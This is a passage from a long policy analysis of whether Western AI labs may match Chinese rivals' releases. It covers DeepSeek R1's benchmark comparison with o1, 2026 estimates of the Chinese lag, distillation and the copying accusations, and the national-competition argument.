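R1 leads on five tests and o1 on the other five, but the leads differ in size. R1 is never more than 2.5 points ahead. Its lead on AIME amounts to less than a fifth of one problem, since the 2024 competition had only 30. o1 leads by 4.2 points on the science questions, 8.4 on code editing and 16.9 on SimpleQA. DeepSeek's announcement described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", which is fair for mathematics and competitive programming and generous for the rest. (The January paper was more careful. It claimed comparable performance on reasoning tasks and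 conceded that R1 was slightly behind on knowledge.)

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek took the o1 scores from official reports rather than running the tests themselves, because OpenAI's service was hard to use from mainland China. Two companies testing separately may use different prompts or average over different numbers of attempts, so a gap of a point or less could easily come from differences in testing.

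R1 might also have seen some of the questions in training. DeepSeek removed training text that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, but acknowledged that this would miss paraphrased questions. V3's training data ran to July 2024, months after the AIME competition, so discussions of those problems were already online. Problems from after that month are better evidence. The LiveCodeBench problems date from August 2024 to January 2025, and R1 did slightly better on them than o1. On the 2024 Chinese national high-school mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8, almost the same as on AIME. DeepSeek had no olympiad score for the full o1, but o1-mini, a smaller model, got 67.6. R1's mathematics results are therefore unlikely to have come from memorised answers.

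R1's training left the clearest gap in software repair. Checking an attempted repair takes a long time, so DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and R1 scored 49.2% against 42.0% for V3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat both R1 and o1, though it led R1 by only about eight of the test's 500 tasks. A lab that compared R1 only with o1 would have missed that R1 trailed another released model.

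On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, R1-Zero scores 75.8 in the revised paper, level with o1 and more than four points above R1. In the January version it scored 73.3. DeepSeek published the weights of both models, so under a rule with a separate ceiling for each skill, DeepSeek's level in science would be R1-Zero's score, not R1's, even though hardly anyone would choose to use R1-Zero.

### Results from outside DeepSeek

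In the last week of January 2025, a company trying to judge R1 had little outside evidence. The quickest came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On 24 January, four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini in a ranking adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. DeepSeek could not choose the questions or the voters, but the votes record only which answer people preferred, and a visitor who can't solve a hard problem may well prefer a wrong answer.

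On 28 January, Ball (2025) described R1 as the first model to match o1 publicly, in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*. This is a policy writer's judgement, not a test result. It suggests that o1 was the right comparison for the skills R1 was built for, because by his account Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet matched o1.

Anthropic ran its own tests, and Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, described them in written answers to a House committee in September 2025. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, reported that R1 was competitive with American models on mathematics but behind on MMLU and GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's table shows the same pattern. Anthropic sells a competing product and was urging Congress to tighten export controls on chips, so it was no more neutral than DeepSeek. But the two companies had different things to gain, so their agreement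 about R1's strengths and weaknesses is reassuring.

Clark also wrote that the R1 models had no capabilities "that would create materially new national security risks". By Anthropic's assessment, then, R1 apparently hadn't passed any of the danger thresholds that would have triggered the 2024 footnote in the company's safety policy.

The most thorough outside check came too late to inform any decision in January. Before *Nature* published the revised paper, DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models, which Science News called a rarity for an AI company. R1's AIME score in the revised paper was still 79.8. Nature Asia's summary noted that R1 had yet to improve markedly in some areas, including software engineering. Someone auditing a release afterwards can use this evidence, but a company with a model ready to release in January would have had to download R1, buy access to o1, and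 give both the same tests under the same conditions.

### How long the lag was

People have put the lag at anything from about a month to most of a year. They were counting between different events:

| Counting from | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 130 days |
| OpenAI releases the full o1 in ChatGPT, 5 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 46 days |
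| OpenAI opens the full o1 to some outside developers, 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 34 days |
| Anthropic trains Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek trains V3 | 7 to 10 months, according to Amodei |
| American developers reach a given level | Chinese developers reach it with R1 | 6 months, according to Clark |

The longest of the three OpenAI counts, 130 days, starts from the release of o1-preview, a weaker model than the full o1 that DeepSeek claimed to match. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upgraded o1 model brings function calling, image analysis and more*, OpenAI reported scores of 96.4% on mathematics and 76.6% on programming for the full o1, compared with 85.5% and 52.3% for o1-preview. R1 scored 97.3 on MATH-500, far above o1-preview's level, so the count overstates how long DeepSeek took to match o1-preview.

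For the full o1, the answer depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI launched it first in ChatGPT, and *Higher Reasoning* noted that developers could not yet build it into their own products. Developers got access on 17 December, but only if they spent at least $1,000 a month with OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes the full version of its o1 reasoning model available* (2024). DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December version. A drafter who writes "released" should say whether a model available only to some paying customers qualifies.

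OpenAI had a model close to o1 long before it sold one. When OpenAI (2024) introduced o1-preview, it also published test results for the next update, which was still in development. DeepSeek's January paper compares R1-Zero with a model labelled "o1-0912" that scored 94.8 on MATH-500. That score is much too high for o1-preview, so the label almost certainly refers to the unreleased update. If unreleased models count, the lag is closer to 130 days than to 34, minus the time DeepSeek held R1 before releasing it, which outsiders don't know.

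In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had produced a model close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. He was discussing V3, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported, but he didn't name the model in that sentence, so readers could easily apply the figure to R1. He seems to have measured the gap between training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before it, which leaves seven to ten. The gap between releases is about six months, since Anthropic first released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

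Amodei judged R1 itself quite differently, as essentially a replication of o1 at "similar scale with similar results" and less interesting than V3 as engineering. He argued that this use of reinforcement learning was so new that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies with a strong base model could do what OpenAI had done. He gave no estimate of a time lag for R1.

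Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a community article from the day after Amodei's essay, challenged the comparison behind his V3 figure. It pointed out that the Sonnet version that beat V3 at coding was the newer one, from October 2024. If so, Amodei was combining the older model's age with the newer model's scores. The article also noted that Anthropic had no reasoning model yet and might want to play down the importance of such models.

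DeepSeek's own figures partly support both sides. The October Sonnet beat V3 on software repair by 50.8 to 42.0, which fits Amodei's remark about real-world coding, but V3 won on AIME by 39.2 to 16.0. The October Sonnet was only about two months older than V3, so its coding lead shows that DeepSeek was at least two months behind on that skill, but does not show that it was seven months behind. The objection therefore weakens Amodei's seven-month figure more than his view that V3 still trailed in coding.

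A week later, Schneider (2025) interviewed Amodei about the essay for *ChinaTalk*. Amodei widened the range, comparing DeepSeek's costs with those of models "trained half a year to a year ago". He did not say in the interview which version of Sonnet he meant, so his comments don't answer the objection.

Anthropic's figure for Congress is harder to check because Clark gave neither the models nor the dates behind it. He wrote that R1 had "temporarily narrowed the lead" between American and Chinese developers from 18 months to 6. OpenAI had not released any reasoning model by July 2024, six months before R1, so six months can't be the gap between R1 and the public models it most resembled. Anthropic may have averaged across skills, including R1's weaker ones, or counted unreleased models.

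The word "temporarily" is also puzzling. Clark put the next version of R1, from May 2025, about six months behind the American frontier in most of the areas Anthropic tested, so by this measure the lag had not grown in the first four months. He may have meant the period after that, since he went on to say that DeepSeek had released no major model since R1, perhaps to credit export controls.

### What R1 had matched

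On 20 January 2025, R1 was about as good at mathematics and competitive programming as the best released reasoning model, which OpenAI had put on sale five to seven weeks earlier. Outside evidence is consistent with DeepSeek's claim to have matched that model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored far lower than R1 on these tests.

The lag on other skills was longer. R1 scored 30.1 on SimpleQA, while GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model that OpenAI had released in May 2024, scored 38.2. DeepSeek was therefore more than eight months behind in recalling facts. Reinforcement learning on mathematics does little for factual recall, so R1 stayed fairly close to V3's score of 24.9. On software repair, R1 was roughly level with a three-month-old Claude, and on code editing it was well behind o1.

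The benchmark scores also leave out some abilities that customers were paying for. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators, and was worse than existing models at producing output in a fixed structure. OpenAI's December version of o1 could call outside functions and analyse images. A Western lab that wanted to release a model with R1's mathematical ability and o1's tool use could not have cited R1 to justify the tool use.

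R1 had not matched the best unreleased model either. On 20 December 2024, before DeepSeek matched o1, OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, and reported much higher scores for it. OpenAI did not release the full model until April 2025. A rule that counts rivals' unreleased models as well as their released ones would have to include o3 based on scores that almost no outsider could check.

Amodei described DeepSeek's position fairly cautiously. He told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make "frontier or near-frontier models", and that one Chinese company now could too. He called DeepSeek a new competitor, and said that Anthropic's main competitors were whoever released strong models, with or without open weights. It is therefore hard to read "competitor" in Anthropic's policy as excluding labs that give their models away.

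However, he did not expect DeepSeek's position to be secure. He thought staying near the frontier would depend on how many chips it could get, and that reasoning models would soon become too expensive for so many companies to keep up. A lab that counted DeepSeek as a capability rival because of R1 would therefore need to repeat the test for each later release.

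## Measuring how far Chinese models trail in 2026 and how much they copy

Chinese labs released several models in 2026 that a Western lab might cite under a matching rule. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Zhipu had added GLM-5.3 by late August. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 on 17 October, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro by late November.

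Estimates of how far Chinese models trail range from just over three months to about eight. A lab that cites one of these models as a rival to match also needs to know where the model's abilities came from. If a Chinese company trained the model on outputs from the lab's own models, the lab would partly be matching its own work.

### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models (those with private weights) by an average of four months on this index. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test was lenient, because Epoch recalculated the scores from many random resamples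 of the benchmark results and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, shows how the stricter count works. Released on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release, and its lag grew by a day every day after that. Epoch's average includes this waiting time between open releases, whereas most other estimates count the lag only up to the release date.

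The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six months therefore seems to summarize Epoch's data better than four.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked only at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models from the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched the five-month-old Opus 4.5. UK AISI also ran the models in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven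 months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking, so V4 Pro trailed the frontier by more than seven months on this test. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, found a longer lag. In April 2026 CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. CAISI adapted a statistical method from school examinations. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each question $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model answers correctly with probability

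$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, released the same month as V4 Pro, scored 1,260. Opus 4.6's odds were thus about three times V4 Pro's, and GPT-5.5's were more than twelve times V4 Pro's. CAISI had earlier judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones.

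The results for Kimi K3 depended heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website users see) on the voting site Arena. A week later, the British and American institutes tested K3 on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also gave K3 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome. K3 never turned one into full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 on average.

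GLM-5.3 apparently did better soon afterwards. In a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that an unnamed American developer had found Zhipu's newest model able to build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in its entry for 16 October 2026, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's own index of cyber tests. Epoch's figure is the safer one to use, because the committee did not name its source and a model can catch up sooner on one skill, such as building exploits, than across the whole index.

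The shortest estimate of the lag comes from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a mix of difficult benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 of the index in June 2026, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Fable 5, scored 60.

| Source | Chinese or open model | Tests | Lag |
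|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open model, January to May 2026 | Broad index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter count |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
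| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's eight months rests partly on held-out tests, whose questions the developer can't have seen, as well as on public ones. These are some of the scores in per cent:

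| Test | What it measures | Held out? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Moving software to another programming language | Yes | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Yes | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | No | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | No | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | No | 90 | 91 | 96 |
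| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | No | 97 | 92 | 100 |

The two software tests make the most useful comparison. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public test and by 16 on the one CAISI had kept private. It beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics, though all three models scored so close to 100 that the test could hardly separate them. A lab could therefore reasonably say that V4 Pro had matched a two-month-old American model in mathematics, but not in software engineering.

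Epoch suspects that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* estimated that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warned that private tests can overstate the gap, because people who run them often use third-party hosts for Chinese models, and a badly configured host makes a model perform worse. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro on chips it rented itself and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's GPQA score.

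The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which rules out the easiest way to cheat, and UK AISI's longer hacking test also put V4 Pro more than seven months behind. However, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the paid coding work that people use Claude for, which they say was never true of R1. These models are evidently useful beyond benchmarks, even if their public scores overstate their ability.

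Open models and Chinese models are also different groups. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch put the lag of open models at three months over roughly the same period, to October 2025. In the earlier years, strong open models from Meta, an American company, shortened the open lag but not the Chinese one. By 2026 Chinese companies made most of the leading open models, but Alibaba kept its best Qwen models closed. A rule about Chinese rivals should use the figure for Chinese models and include closed ones such as Qwen 3.6 Max.

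All these estimates measure the lag from the American model's release. The lag would be longer if they measured it from the end of the model's training, as Dario Amodei did for DeepSeek V3, or if they included strong models that American labs hold back, such as Mythos Preview, which its developer showed to some outsiders but didn't put on general sale.

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, adds a distinction between gaps that look backward and gaps that look forward. Looking back, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks because it equalled a model from February. But in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen, and nobody could tell in June how long Zhipu would need to follow. The backward count says nothing about that. For a matching rule it is still the right one, since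 the ceiling depends on what a rival has already released.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the bigger problem is that a percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise. K2.6's index score was only about 5 per cent below that of GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, yet K2.6 was at least five months behind.

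Comparing scores from different versions of an index causes similar trouble. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, at 47. Five months earlier, GLM-5.2 had scored 51. The best Chinese score was lower in November because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, not because Chinese models had got worse. The article also described the lag of six to seven months that Epoch found for GLM-5.3 as a gap in "intelligence", although Epoch had measured only cyber skills.

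It is unclear whether the lag is growing. UK AISI found it shrinking in hacking, CAISI found it widening overall, and Epoch's estimate of the lag for open models rose from three months to four. Tang Jie of Zhipu has suggested that the gap may be widening, though saying so is presumably against his interest. A drafter who needs one figure for overall capability in 2026 could use six to eight months, but the lag for any particular skill will probably differ.

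On the November scores, Chinese labs do not raise anyone's overall limit. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models that scored between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2, so even Anthropic, the leader, had Western rivals closer behind it than Moonshot. In front-end coding, however, Kimi K3 would have raised the limit for every Western lab in July if the rule had set a separate limit for that skill and accepted Arena's votes as the test.

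### What distillation can transfer

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its original form the student sees how likely the teacher thinks every possible next word is. If the teacher gives word $w$ the probability $p_T(w)$ and the student gives it $p_S(w)$, training reduces the difference

$$\sum_w p_T(w)\,\log\frac{p_T(w)}{p_S(w)}$$

A company that copies a rival's commercial model usually gets only the text the model produces. It sends the model many questions, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to predict the rest word by word. Text provides less information per word than the rival model's full set of word probabilities would, but this method requires only an account with the rival.

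DeepSeek openly demonstrated how well this works by using R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the training material was about 4 billion tokens, from 800,000 examples. The largest student, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition against R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on GPQA against 71.5%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, retained narrow skills much better than broad knowledge, scoring 83.9% on an easier set of mathematics problems but only 28.9% on AIME and 33.8% on GPQA.

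In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as Zhipu and the Shanghai start-up MiniMax combined. In its essay, Epoch guesses, with little confidence, that distillation cuts the computing a lab needs several-fold, which would close much of a tenfold gap but not all of it. The evidence is patchy and comes from examples like Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, though distillation was only part of its recipe.

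The savings may matter more now than they did for R1. Copied answers are most useful in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this stage took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

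Distillation has limits. A lab can't distill a model that its developer keeps private, and a distilled model may do well on familiar benchmarks but poorly elsewhere. It usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, and the copying lab has to build that system itself. Distillation mainly helps a lab catch up, and the lab has to add something of its own to overtake the model it copied.

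Copying a method is different from copying outputs. If following another lab's idea disqualified a lab as a rival, very few labs would qualify. After OpenAI announced o1, several labs built reasoning models within months because they now knew it could be done. Epoch's essay mentions a rumour that Anthropic did it in about two weeks.

### The evidence of copying

For the purposes of a matching rule, a Chinese model is independent of Lab A's models if it would have scored about as well without their outputs. Proving otherwise requires showing that the Chinese lab trained on those outputs and that this noticeably raised the model's score. The public accusations mostly concern whether the training happened.

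OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, but it published no logs or samples that outsiders could check. In the revised R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had not deliberately added output from OpenAI's models to V3-Base's training text, although some of the web pages in it contained many answers written by those models. Both accounts could be partly true. For R1's mathematics, R1-Zero's training is better evidence than either company's word. R1-Zero made its large gains on AIME without worked solutions to imitate, so most of that skill came from DeepSeek's own training, whatever was in the base model.

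In February 2026, Anthropic made a more specific accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed at least 10 million of them to MiniMax, so most of the alleged copying didn't involve DeepSeek. At about 10,000 tokens per exchange, an estimate Epoch's essay takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert, MiniMax would have collected 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Anthropic can count the exchanges in its logs, but it can't tell from them what the Chinese companies did with the text or how much their models improved as a result.

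Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has since gone further and accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. The Decoder suggested in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that K3's weak hacking results lent this some support, since a copy might do well on common tasks and fail on harder ones. But there are other possible explanations. The American models on sale have safeguards that block many hacking requests, so there would be less to copy, and Moonshot may have put little effort into K3's hacking ability.

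The House committees wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models. Their sources include a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken this way. "Much" is too vague to tell us how many points to subtract from a model's score, and the committees were also arguing for penalties on copying and for an American alternative to Chinese open models.

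Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Outsiders can test these denials a little by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. According to Epoch's essay, one could conclude from such comparisons that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. The essay gives this method little weight, partly because people have used similar evidence to suggest that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

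The accusations make it likely that some Chinese labs trained on American outputs, with the strongest case against MiniMax, but they don't show how much any model gained from this. Anthropic's February accusation didn't name Alibaba, Xiaomi or Zhipu, whose GLM models have some of the best hacking results. That doesn't clear them, but it would be unfair to treat all Chinese models as copies because of what Anthropic found about three companies.

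### When a lab's own model comes back as a rival's

Copying matters most to the lab that was copied. In the earlier example, Lab A leads with a model at 90 and has a ceiling of 84. If a Chinese lab distils A's model and reaches 87, A's ceiling rises by three points because another company copied A's own work. Labs B and C gain nothing from the copy.

Copying does limited damage under a strict matching rule, because A can't use a copy that stays below its teacher to justify passing its own record. But the copy may hide an earlier breach. If A broke the rule by releasing the model at 90, the copy lets A release more models at 87 that the rule would otherwise forbid.

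The looser promise, to hold back only while leading, fares much worse. Suppose again that A must hold back whenever its lead is 5 points or more:

| Event | A's best model | Best rival | A's lead | Must A hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has only Western rivals | 90 | 84 | 6 | Yes |
| A Chinese lab copies A's model | 90 | 87 | 3 | No |
| A releases a stronger model | 95 | 87 | 8 | Yes |
| The Chinese lab copies that one too | 95 | 92 | 3 | No |

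This can go on indefinitely even if no other lab makes any progress. If each copy takes six months, the promise delays A by six months a round, and A is waiting only for someone to imitate it.

The ceiling is harder to set when a Chinese lab adds good work of its own to what it copied. Suppose its model reaches 93 after training on A's outputs and would have reached 85 without them. A's ceiling should then be 85, while B and C may count the full 93, because none of it came from them. The same Chinese model can therefore be a rival to one Western lab and partly a copy to another. However, no one can observe the 85, and the best available estimate of what distillation saves, "several-fold", is far too rough to calculate it.

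The rule also changes a lab's incentive to look for evidence of copying. Today, an American lab that accuses a Chinese lab of copying helps its case for tighter controls. If copied models didn't count towards the American lab's ceiling, every proven case could lower the limit on its releases, so it would have less reason to search its logs. Someone outside the lab should therefore be able to examine those logs.

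### Whether slower American labs would slow Chinese ones

If Chinese labs depend on American models, American restraint should slow them too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes this argument for government limits on all American developers. Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. The project, which forecasts AI progress, puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped.

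From those two figures one can work out how much copying would have to matter. Suppose Chinese labs now move at the same speed as American ones, and a share $s$ of that speed comes from American models and ideas. If America stops and this help ends at once, a lead of $L$ months lasts for

$$T = \frac{L}{1-s}$$

With $T$ at twelve months and $L$ at six, $s$ is one half. But the help wouldn't end at once, because the existing American models would still be on sale and Chinese labs could go on learning from them. If the benefit instead shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, copying has to account for a larger share of today's speed to make the lead last a year:

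| American lead | Share needed if the help ends at once | Share needed if it fades as the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 67% | 94% |
| 6 months | 50% | 80% |
| 8 months | 33% | 58% |

The figures in the last column are high. They would be easier to believe if most Chinese progress clearly came from copying, but the evidence on distillation doesn't show that. Epoch's essay offers another explanation for the steady lag, which is that the gap in computing power hasn't changed much either. A lab whose computing power grows as fast as its rival's, but from a lower base, will stay about the same distance behind even if it copies nothing.

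A rough calculation gives more support to the AI Futures Project. Suppose a lab's effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows ninefold in a year. A Chinese lab with a tenfold shortage would then be about a year behind if it relied on its own efforts. If distillation made up for a factor of three, the lag would fall to about six and a half months, which is close to what Epoch and CAISI measured. But the ninefold growth is only an illustration, the factor of three is one interpretation of a guess, and the calculation assumes that Chinese algorithms would improve just as fast without American ideas. They may improve more slowly, since the essay notes that American companies with the most computing power produced many of the biggest ideas, including reasoning models.

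Events in late 2026 were a poor test of the claim, because a longer Chinese lag could have come from either obstacles to distillation or a shortage of chips. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and DeepSeek was reportedly struggling because American labs hide their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware suggested that the lag might grow to nine months. But the US government was also cutting off Chinese labs' access to rented chips in other Asian countries, and Zhipu reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips.

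A slowdown across all American labs would probably slow Chinese labs somewhat, though a full year's leeway is optimistic. A matching rule at one company would do much less. It limits what that company releases, and so what anyone can distil from it, but a Chinese lab can distil from another American model instead. DeepSeek may already have done this when its outputs began to resemble Gemini's. Chinese labs would lose the best model to distil from only if the leading lab held back, and then only until the next American lab caught up.

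## Judging whether national competition permits matching

A lab that releases a model as strong as a Chinese rival's can cite the rival's release, which is all a matching rule requires. It may also give a bigger reason, that the West has to keep up because a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. This national-competition argument usually runs as follows:

1. A Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous for the rest of the world.
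2. If a Western lab holds back, a Chinese lead becomes more likely.
3. So the lab may keep up, and perhaps must, even if it would otherwise have held back.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because releasing a strong model can do harm too. Suppose that the lab's restraint raises the probability of a Chinese lead by $\Delta p$, that such a lead would do harm $D$, and that the restraint would prevent harm $H$. The argument justifies a release only if

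$$\Delta p \times D > H$$

Most people who make the argument focus on showing that $D$ is enormous. Someone drafting a rule for a single company also has to consider $\Delta p$, which may be close to zero.

### Why people want America ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the most far-reaching version in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, to do the work of billions of scientists and fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost at least 20,000. If AI speeds up research as much as he expects, a lead of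 one to three years could make a war equally lopsided, and he thinks a few months might be enough.

He also wants a lead for safety. A country two years ahead can "cash in" part of its lead, for instance by delaying for six months at a critical moment to make sure its systems are under control, while a country two months ahead would lose its lead by waiting that long. All of this depends on research accelerating sharply once AI systems do it themselves. If progress stays gradual, a lag of a few months is unlikely to decide a war.

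Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, relies more on what the Chinese state already does with AI. Anthropic says the state uses it to censor speech, repress ethnic minorities and hack foreign companies and governments, and that the Chinese army uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's best example is its own Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them into an attack. It argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it. Anthropic also says that by 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results. It estimates that the US leads by "at least several months" and wants that lead to be 12 to 24 months by 2028.

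Dario Amodei repeated the warning in an essay in September 2026. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as agreeing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". His reasons were that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems and that, if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

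President Trump shares Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead but not his fear of the technology. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in the days after the essay appeared, according to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), and he dismissed people who wanted guardrails as "bringing up things that won't happen". In terms of the inequality, Trump treats $D$ as very high and $H$ as near zero, so almost any restraint looks like a mistake. Amodei thinks both are large, so he has to work out how much restraint is acceptable.

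### A match falls short of a lead

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Anthropic would be satisfied with parity. Anthropic warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies on both sides would rush out models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-month lead leaves "no margin at all for safety". A lab that only matched its Chinese rivals would help produce the close race that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want to avoid.

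The argument is therefore a poor reason to count Chinese labs as rivals. While they trail several American labs, as they did in late 2026, counting them does not raise the overall level of capability that the rule allows any lab to reach. Counting them would matter if a Chinese lab took the lead, but anyone who accepts the two premises would then want Western labs to surpass the Chinese model, which the rule forbids.

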